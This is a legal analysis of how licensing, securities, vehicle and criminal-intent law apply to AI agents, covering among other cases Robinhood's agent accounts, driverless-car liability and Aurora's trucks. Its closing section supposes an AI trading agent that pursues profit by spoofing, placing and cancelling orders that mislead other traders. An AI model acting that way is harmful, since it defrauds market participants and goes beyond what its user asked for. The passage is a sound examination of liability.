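The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) defended the licensing rules on safety grounds, arguing that a refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. It complained that it learned of the pilot only after the launch, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the later ones, when most patients could receive their drugs before a doctor reviews their case.

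Licensing also gives a regulator someone to discipline. A doctor who repeatedly prescribes carelessly can lose their career, which gives doctors a strong incentive to be careful. A company faces different incentives, and health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)).

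Critics reply that licensing also protects professionals from competition. Kalish writes that an Illinois court in 1841 justified the rules as protecting litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders", but that lawyers later faced competition from corporations that did legal work. According to Southern Illinois Now, the Illinois therapy Act is meant both to protect patients from unqualified AI and to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers.

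Restricting AI leaves people with less help when they can't get a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. In Utah, up to 500,000 people lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. But a bad answer can be worse than none. Dela Torre's lawyer had already given her the right advice, and ChatGPT's answers allegedly led her to reject it.

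The case for flexibility in licensing is strongest for routine tasks, such as prescription refills, where the state can measure errors and a human can take over. It is weaker for therapy, where a chatbot may miss a crisis and there may be nobody else who sees the conversation.

### The free-speech defence

Legal advice and talk therapy consist largely of words, so a developer could argue that licensing laws violate the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. It also said that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech.

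Lower courts have since been fairly receptive to licensing rules. In 2025 the Second Circuit overturned an injunction that had let the nonprofit Upsolve train non-lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. It held that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the strict scrutiny usually applied to laws targeting what people say. In August 2026 the Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors obtain a local licence for video consultations, citing a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine (Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*).

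AI developers have an additional difficulty, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. At an early stage of a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. Users have a somewhat better argument, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

The defence is weakest when a chatbot falsely claims to hold a medical licence, because states can prohibit false claims made to sell a service. It is stronger against Illinois's therapy ban, which applies even if the provider discloses that the therapist is an AI and the user prefers it.

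## How do securities laws apply to agents that advise and trade?

In the United States, a company that trades securities (investments such as shares and bonds) for customers, or advises customers on them for pay, generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. An AI agent cannot register, but the company behind it can, and a registered firm keeps all its duties when it uses AI. The law is much less settled when an unregistered developer's agent trades in a customer's own brokerage account. The brokerage Robinhood has allowed this since May 2026.

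### Brokers and investment advisers

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as a person whose business is "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". To apply this definition, courts and the SEC look at what a company does, including whether it solicits trades, handles orders or customers' money, and earns a commission on each trade.

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person in the business of providing securities advice or analysis for compensation. The SEC reads "compensation" broadly, so a monthly subscription or a share of the revenue from customers' trades could count. "Person" includes companies both in this Act and in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which defines brokers. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that a company could be a broker if it develops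 or runs an AI tool for placing other people's trades. If the tool generates investment advice, the company might also have to register as an adviser.

| Party | Is it a broker? | Is it an investment adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose AI model | Probably not, if it only supplies the model | Possibly, if it sells a product that regularly recommends particular securities |
| Maker of a trading agent | Possibly, especially if it transmits orders or earns a fee per trade | Probably, if it charges users and the agent chooses investments for each of them |
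| Brokerage that lets agents connect | Yes, and it has already registered | Usually not, if any advice is incidental to its brokerage business and it charges nothing extra for it |
| User trading for their own account | No, because the trades are for nobody else | No, unless they also advise others for pay |

One company can be in two of these rows. OpenAI, for instance, supplies models to other businesses and also runs its own agents.

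SEC staff have long taken the view that anyone who gives paid advice on specific securities is in the business of giving investment advice, unless they do so only on rare, isolated occasions. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it is not in that business because few of its users' questions concern shares, but a popular chatbot probably answers such questions every day. The Advisers Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is "solely incidental" to their profession, but it does not list software developers.

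### *Lowe v. SEC* and personalised advice

The Advisers Act also excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after Lowe was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

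The Court ruled for Lowe. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to regulate personal relationships between advisers and clients, whereas the newsletters offered the same commentary to every subscriber. It also saw no sign that Lowe had timed them to particular market events.

An AI system that sends all its subscribers the same weekly list of shares might qualify for the exclusion. An agent that reads a user's holdings, asks when they plan to retire and then picks investments for them probably would not, because it is doing what a personal adviser does. Many trading agents also respond to market events, for example by buying a share whenever its price falls 5%.

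*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) weakens a developer's argument that it sells the same software to everyone and that each user decides how to use it. The seller of a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, urged them to follow its signals without second-guessing. A federal appeals court held that the seller should have registered as a commodity trading advisor, the futures-market equivalent of an investment adviser. It also rejected a free-speech defence because customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically. Futures law has its own definitions, so *Vartuli* does not decide how the Advisers Act applies. But an AI agent that carries out its own recommendations leaves even less to the customer's judgement than Recurrence did.

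### Robinhood's accounts for agents

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to a dedicated trading account. An agent can spend only the money in that account. However, according to a LexBlog article by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including balances and order history. At launch, agents could trade only shares, though Robinhood said options, cryptocurrency and futures would follow.

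Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, compared with a customer base of 27.7 million. Some appeared to use their agents mainly for research.

Robinhood's terms place responsibility for trades on the customer. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" and that an agent can trade without their approval if they have told it not to ask. The launch disclosures add that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders.

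These terms could help Robinhood if a customer sues over a bad trade, but they do not release it from its duties as a broker, because section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. The terms also do not determine who has broken the law, since a private contract cannot make someone guilty of a crime or stop the SEC from pursuing Robinhood. Husch Blackwell's lawyers, however, read the assumption of risk as suggesting that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent.

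Robinhood's statement that it does not recommend the agents may matter more, because a broker's duty to act in a customer's best interest applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. Its claim that it does not monitor the agents is less convincing. In the same launch announcement, Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. A regulator could reasonably ask why a firm with access to these records never checks them for obvious problems.

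Such disclaimers are even weaker when the brokerage supplies the agent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which sets terms for employees testing an in-house agent before its release, describes an AI model from Anthropic working with Robinhood's own tools. The terms say that the agent gives no investment advice and that its output comes from the model, not from Robinhood. They also make the tester responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, even if unintended. But a brokerage can hardly describe an agent as an outside product if it builds the agent, connects it to customers' accounts and lets it choose trades. The legal test for a recommendation also depends on what the firm does, whatever its terms call it.

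Other firms have been more cautious. Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm might see a particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). JPMorgan Chase also blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers. Schwab does let AI models connect through a channel it controls, and some clients trade that way, but the models cannot move money out of an account.

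### Coinbase's registered adviser

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase took a different approach with Coinbase Advisor, an AI service that recommends investments. It began offering the service to US Coinbase One subscribers on June 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. The AI model itself is not registered, so reports of a "registered AI adviser" can mislead. As DIGIT explains, the registration belongs to a separate company, Coinbase Advisors, LLC. That company has been registered with the SEC since May 27, 2026, according to FINTRX's *Coinbase Advisors*, an entry in a data vendor's directory. It is also a registered commodity trading advisor.

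Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a summary that SEC-registered firms must give retail investors, acknowledges that the company has to act in its clients' best interest. The company promises to review the model's outputs periodically to check that recommendations match the service's stated objectives. The form also discloses a conflict of interest: the advice is free, but the company may share in the revenue that other Coinbase businesses earn when clients trade.

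Coinbase Advisor only gives advice. Clients place the trades themselves, and the company does not monitor their accounts. The service has less power over a client's money than an agent in a Robinhood account, yet the company behind it has accepted more legal responsibility. Coinbase warns that the outputs may be inaccurate or incomplete and should not be a client's only source of information, but a registered adviser cannot use a warning to waive its duty of care.

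### The SEC and CFTC on crypto interfaces

Regulators have addressed a related question about cryptocurrency apps: when does software that helps people trade make its provider a broker? The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), issued on April 13, covers apps and websites that turn a user's instructions into commands for a blockchain. The user must hold their own cryptocurrency and sign each transaction from their own digital wallet. SEC staff will not object if the provider of such an interface operates without registering as a broker, provided that it meets a long list of conditions. These include:

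- letting users change any default settings
- not soliciting particular trades
- displaying possible routes for a trade without calling one the "best price"
- charging users a fixed fee that does not depend on the product or trading venue
- exercising no discretion over transactions.

The fee condition in the SEC staff statement allows a provider to charge a percentage of every trade, even though the SEC has long treated such pay as a "hallmark" of a broker, as Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes. But the statement does not cover providers that make investment recommendations, hold users' money or route orders.

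An AI agent could meet these conditions if it only translated "buy 10 of this token at no more than $50 each" into code for the user to sign, but not if it chose the token, because it would then be making the decision. The statement covers only crypto assets that are securities, so it would not help the maker of an agent that trades ordinary shares through Robinhood. It has no legal force, and it lapses after five years unless the SEC acts sooner. A provider that fails its conditions is not automatically a broker. *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, calls the statement a "map of risk" and says the line between a neutral tool and an implicit recommendation remains unclear.

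The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had already given similar relief to Phantom Technologies, a crypto wallet developer. It allowed Phantom to offer a trading interface without registering as an introducing broker, a firm that brings in customers' orders but does not hold their money. The relief applies only to Phantom and has conditions, but Alston & Bird expect other companies to look to it for guidance. *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, objects to parts of the SEC staff's approach.

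### What a registered firm must do

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US brokerages under the SEC's supervision. It applies the same rules to AI as to any other technology. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. A firm that lets an AI agent recommend shares must therefore decide who checks the recommendations, how often, and what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

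FINRA's *GenAI*, part of a December 2025 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider limiting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a human should step in. In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer described the agents that member firms were beginning to explore, including a type that analyses markets, develops strategies and executes trades (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). The article says that it creates no new requirements. Both publications are about agents that firms use, and neither explains how a brokerage should handle a customer's own agent.

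Debevoise points out that human review can also make a firm miss opportunities, because one that an AI system spots may disappear before anyone can check it. The firm could set limits in advance instead of approving every trade, but it would still have to show that those limits were reasonable.

Brokerages also generally have to keep details of each order for at least three years, and advisers must keep most of their required records for five. An order record shows what an agent bought and when, but not why. FINRA suggests that firms also store prompts and outputs and note which version of a model they used. These records would make a bad recommendation much easier to investigate.

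Under Regulation Best Interest, a brokerage that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. Debevoise explains that the firm has to consider the customer's circumstances, the costs and the reasonably available alternatives, so passing on an AI model's answer to a generic prompt would probably break the rule. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that SEC examiners planned new reviews of brokerages' compliance with the regulation over the following year. Registered advisers have a broader fiduciary duty that lasts throughout the relationship.

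Firms must also be honest about their use of software. Debevoise cites the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital, an investment manager that failed to disclose that an algorithm was managing a significant portion of clients' money and doing worse than the firm's human traders.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokerages that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokerages must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The brokerage must generally control these checks itself. The rule suits AI agents well because it applies to orders regardless of who or what generated them.

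The 2012 losses at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, show what can happen without effective controls. Shortly before August 1, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened that day, customers' orders activated an old, unused function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders to the market because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

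Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that received the trades had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

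In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC needed to show only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at Knight had intended the trades. If an AI agent mistakenly placed thousands of orders, the same issue would arise about the controls of the brokerage that gave it market access.

The rule protects markets and brokerages from runaway orders more than it protects customers from bad investments. Robinhood's dedicated accounts already limit how much an agent can spend, but an agent could still pass every pre-trade check while putting all of a customer's $5,000 into one risky company.

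### When an unregistered developer's agent makes the trade

Suppose a user deposits $5,000 in such an account and tells an agent to invest it cautiously for retirement. The agent puts everything into a small drug company whose shares then fall 60%, so the user loses $3,000. If a registered adviser had chosen the shares, with or without AI, it would have had to show that they suited this customer. The brokerage can say it recommended nothing, and the developer can say it only sold software.

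No SEC or FINRA rule expressly requires the developer in this example to act in the user's best interest, test its agent's trading or keep records of why the agent chose the shares, and none specifically requires the brokerage to vet the agent. The developer might already owe some of these duties if it meets the definition of an investment adviser, which depends on how the SEC or a court applies the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to its product. The general ban on securities fraud also covers unregistered developers, though it usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind.

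Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in December 2025 that it was an open question when an AI system might need to register and who should be liable for misleading advice, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025).

Seven House Democrats pressed the SEC on these points in a letter of June 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They asked 13 questions, including when an agent's developer must register and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the brokerage's duties, and requested answers by July 31. They also warned that agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once, making markets more volatile. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software, which the agency had withdrawn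 in 2025.

Even a ruling that the developer should have registered might not help the user much. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice, but not to recover their investment losses. The user might get back a $20 monthly subscription, but would need a claim under other law, such as negligence or breach of contract, to recover the $3,000.

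## Who is the driver when software drives?

The legal driver of a driverless car may be the software, the company that owns the software, or nobody, depending on the rule and the place. Lawmakers have had longer to adapt the law to self-driving cars than to other AI agents. Nevada passed the first US statute on self-driving cars in 2011, more than a decade before OpenAI released its Operator agent.

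In the United States, federal law governs how manufacturers build vehicles, while state law mostly governs what the vehicles do on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and a state cannot set a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and require insurance. Both sets of rules traditionally assume a human driver. A safety standard may require a pedal for the driver's foot, and a traffic law may require an officer to ticket the driver.

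### NHTSA's letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how its safety standards applied to a car Google was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal regulations defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", a definition no occupant of Google's car could meet. NHTSA (2016) reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", and agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver for that design.

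The letter only interpreted design standards, so its effect was narrower than headlines such as IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* might suggest. It did not license the software to drive or make it liable for a crash, and it often left open whether Google's car met the standards.

Whether the car complied also depended on the rest of each requirement. One standard requires certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver here too, but it had no test for whether a light is "visible" to a computer. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA enforces the standards by testing, so without a test the agency could not conclude that the car complied.

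Another standard requires a car's brakes to work "by means of a foot control". Google's software could not use a foot control, so the design did not meet the standard even if the software counted as the driver. NHTSA can interpret unclear words in its regulations, but it needs a formal rulemaking to change clear ones. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions in the meantime.

### Gear displays and brake pedals

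NHTSA has since begun to change the wording itself. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a proposal published in March, would drop the requirement to display the selected gear in self-driving vehicles without manual driving controls. The display helps a human avoid shifting into the wrong gear. Software that does the shifting already has the gear information, so the display would prevent no errors. A car with manual controls would still need the display, even if it could also drive itself.

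Brakes are different because people outside the car also depend on them. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes a later proposal to remove the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that only software can drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distances as others, though manufacturers could use different tests to prove it. NHTSA has also proposed changes to its standards on windscreen wiping and defrosting and on tyre labels. Another proposal would allow special lights that identify driverless vehicles (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*).

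None of these changes would test whether the software drives well. A car with excellent brakes can still hit a cyclist its software failed to notice. States require human drivers to pass a driving test, but no federal standard requires one for software. NHTSA has started work on such a standard, and for now relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Before that, it learned of such crashes haphazardly, for example from the news.

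Manufacturers can also apply for exemptions from the existing standards. Under the approach in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency can first allow a limited service, then widen its permission as the software improves. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received what Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls the first commercial exemption for a driverless car.

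### California: a ticket with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no human driver to receive it. Parking tickets do not raise this problem, because the vehicle's registered owner is responsible for them. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024.

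California had already passed a remedy, which took effect on July 1, 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company that makes the self-driving technology. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene, and may first tell the company's remote operator about it.

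The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer requests a priority review because the car appeared to put someone at risk of injury. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit to run driverless cars.

The notice carries no fine. But California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that regulations adopted in April 2026 let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Such limits suit software better than fines do. A $250 ticket might make one person more careful, but a large robotaxi company could treat it as a minor business expense. A ban on driving in heavy rain would cost the company fares and apply to every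 car with the same faulty software. However, the DMV can choose not to act, so a single illegal U-turn may carry no penalty.

The regulations also provide a substitute for a police officer waving traffic away from a fire. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials electronically close an area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

### Florida, Texas and the UK

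Other legislatures have decided in advance who answers for a driverless car's traffic violations. If such a car runs a red light, the main possibilities are as follows:

| Place | Who answers for the violation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California | The maker of the self-driving technology | A notice, and possibly limits on the company's permit |
| Florida | The automated driving system, which the law deems to be the operator | Unclear from the definition alone, because software cannot pay a fine |
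| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system, which the law treats as the operator | The owner can receive a ticket |
| UK, once its new rules are fully in force | A company the government has authorised or licensed | Regulatory penalties, including fines and loss of authorisation |

Florida's rule applies traffic law to a car with nobody in it but doesn't identify a legal person to punish. Texas avoids this problem by holding the system's owner responsible. That works well when a robotaxi company owns both its cars and its software. But it could be unfair to a family that buys a self-driving car, if a court decides that the family owns a system the family cannot change.

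The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with that risk by separating the person in the driving seat from the company responsible for the driving. Before a car can qualify as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The company, called an authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute and have sufficient financial resources. The car must drive safely and legally, at least as well as careful and competent human drivers.

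While the car drives itself, a person who could take over is its "user-in-charge". This person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding. They remain responsible for other matters, including insurance, and must take control if the car signals them to and gives enough warning. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it.

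The Act defines a "traffic infraction" as something the car does that would be an offence if a human were driving. The company is not convicted of the driving offence, such as speeding, but the infraction can lead to an investigation, an order to fix the problem, a fine or the loss of authorisation. The company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information to the regulator, and the penalties increase if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

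### The dispute over warning triangles

Federal rules for commercial trucks cover drivers' conduct as well as vehicle design. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's notice *Application for Exemption From Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026) describes one such rule. When a truck breaks down on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, place three reflective triangles or at least six flares at specified points around the truck. Treating the software as the driver would not satisfy this rule, because software cannot place the triangles or flares.

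Waymo and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking's triangle-shaped problem goes to court* reports that FMCSA refused in December 2024 and that Aurora sued, arguing that the refusal was arbitrary. In the meantime, Aurora relied on people in its other trucks. It told Land Line that its trucks were often about ten minutes apart, so someone could usually reach a stopped truck and set out the triangles. This is a weak basis for complying with a ten-minute limit, because the trucks were only "often" close enough, and the person who arrived would not have been the stopped truck's driver.

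In October 2025 FMCSA granted Aurora a three-month waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. Further waivers followed, and the dispute ended with a five-year exemption that took effect on October 7, 2026. The exemption covers Aurora and any other company that has equivalent trucks, notifies FMCSA, and meets the conditions.

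In *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, Cruz (2026) reports that the amber lights must start flashing within five minutes and have backup power. Trucks using the exemption must be able to drive themselves within a defined area or set of conditions, and they may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Their operators must file annual reports and notify FMCSA of certain crashes within five days.

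An association of independent truckers objected that Aurora had not tested the lights in enough kinds of weather, traffic and road conditions. The evidence was limited. In the first three months of the waiver, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, but the lights were on for only about 10 hours in total. No collisions occurred while the trucks were stopped with the lights on. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, one sponsored by Waymo and one written by Aurora. But warning triangles can blow over, and placing them puts a person on foot next to fast traffic. The reports required by the exemption should gradually provide better evidence.

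Exemptions may not be the permanent solution. The US Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy includes plans for regulations on driverless trucks, according to Lockridge's *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026). Some states' rules face opposition. California began allowing tests of heavy self-driving trucks in 2026, and the Teamsters union sued the DMV over the new regulations, according to Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026).

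### *Benavides v. Tesla*: a human driver and partly automated driving

The law still treats the human in a partly automated car as its driver, but the manufacturer may share the blame for a crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which could keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed but required the driver to supervise it. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and two people standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

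Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, the total reported in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

McGee was plainly careless. The product liability case against Tesla was that it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and did not adequately warn them about its limits. The company's marketing also made it harder to put all the responsibility on the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The video later turned out to be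 staged. The UK Act would make some advertising of this kind a crime, because it prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can safely drive itself without supervision.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026. A coalition of business groups urged the court to reverse the verdict, arguing that it would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

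The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla does not deserve punishment for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault. But punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was, and a company can be responsible for a third of an accident and still have behaved recklessly. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability and restrict punitive damages in such cases died in committee in March.

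### Which solutions would work for other AI agents?

NHTSA's approach to gear displays and brake pedals could work for agents that shop or make phone calls. Legislators can ask what a requirement achieves, drop it if it serves no purpose when software acts, and otherwise look for another way to achieve the same result. When only the agent sees a price disclosure, for example, the law could require the agent's provider to send the total to the user's phone before completing the purchase, unless the user has chosen a spending limit instead.

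The UK's method of making a company accept responsibility in advance could also work wherever an agent needs permission to operate. For example, a card network could refuse payments from an agent until its provider agreed to cover specified errors. Imposing this on every agent would be much harder, because people can run AI models on their own computers without asking anyone. A car needs a number plate to use public roads, and police can stop it and check its insurance, whereas a parts shop may not know that an AI agent placed an order.

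California's notices depend on that visibility. Under a similar system for AI agents, a shop that noticed an agent breaking a consumer protection rule would need to know which company to notify, and a regulator would need a permit it could restrict. The registry in the proposed AI AGENT Act might identify agents as number plates identify cars, but a registry alone would not give regulators a power like the DMV's to reduce the size of a company's fleet. The closest existing equivalents, such as Utah's agreement with Doctronic, are in licensed fields. Elsewhere, private companies have more immediate control, because a platform can block an agent and a card network can stop its payments.

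Crash reporting would also need changes. Victims, witnesses and police can report a car crash even if the company does not, whereas a user may never discover that an agent has agreed to share their personal data. A regulator would therefore need access to the provider's logs, as well as a rule requiring the provider to report known incidents. Compulsory insurance is also easier for cars, because states can check for it when they register a vehicle and insurers have decades of accident claims to help them set prices.

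*Benavides* is more relevant to agents that ask their users for approval. A user who approves a purchase without reading the details resembles a driver who stops watching the road, but the developer may have encouraged that trust by advertising the agent as needing no supervision. A court could consider both the user's carelessness and the developer's design and marketing. However, most bad purchases cause only financial loss, and compensation for that is often harder to recover than compensation for a death or injury.

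## What happens when a rule depends on what someone intended or knew?

Fraud, market manipulation and most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind, and price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. An AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognises, and the person or company using it may not have wanted or foreseen what it did. Prosecutors may therefore be unable to charge anyone, even when they know exactly what the agent did.

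The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced many US states, ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. If a trading agent misleads the market, its owner could be at any of these levels, or at none:

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | The owner tells the agent to mislead other traders |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | The owner sees the agent misleading traders and leaves it running |
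| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a serious risk | The owner ignores repeated warnings from the exchange |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | The owner never checks what the agent does |

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every level of mental state except negligence depends on what was actually in the defendant's mind. Courts usually infer this from the circumstances, and a person who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion may count as knowing the truth. Companies have no minds, so courts treat employees' intent and knowledge as the company's. If no employee knew what the agent was doing, courts have no such intent or knowledge to attribute to the company.

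### A trading agent that cancels its orders

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to trade futures and maximise profit. The agent discovers that its large orders move the price in its favour even if it cancels them before anyone accepts them. It places and cancels such orders hundreds of times, and other traders lose money because they mistake the orders for real demand.

The Commodity Exchange Act bans this practice, called spoofing, and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Intent separates spoofing from ordinary trading, since honest traders also cancel many orders when prices change.

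Using software is no defence for a person who designed it to spoof. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, traded with custom programs. Their programmer testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy", and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017. The user in the example asked only for profit, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the user learned of the pattern and let it continue.

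The developer is also hard to hold responsible. Jitesh Thakkar wrote a program for a trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing, but US prosecutors dropped the charges against Thakkar in 2019 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. The Singapore court in *Quoine* asked what the programmer knew, but that question helps even less when the agent found the pattern by itself.

Reckless trading does not count as spoofing, according to guidance the CFTC issued in 2013. But the CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation covers reckless conduct, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange prohibits orders placed with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading. A user who ignored a warning from the exchange could be liable under either rule, but a user who received no warning and had never heard of spoofing probably would not be.

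Regulators can rely on supervision duties when the trader is a firm. Firms registered with the CFTC must supervise their trading diligently, much as FINRA requires of brokerages, and the CFTC can penalise firms that fail to do so without proving that anyone intended to spoof. In 2017, Citigroup's US brokerage agreed to pay $25 million over spoofing by its traders and related supervision failures. A private individual trading at home has no equivalent duty.

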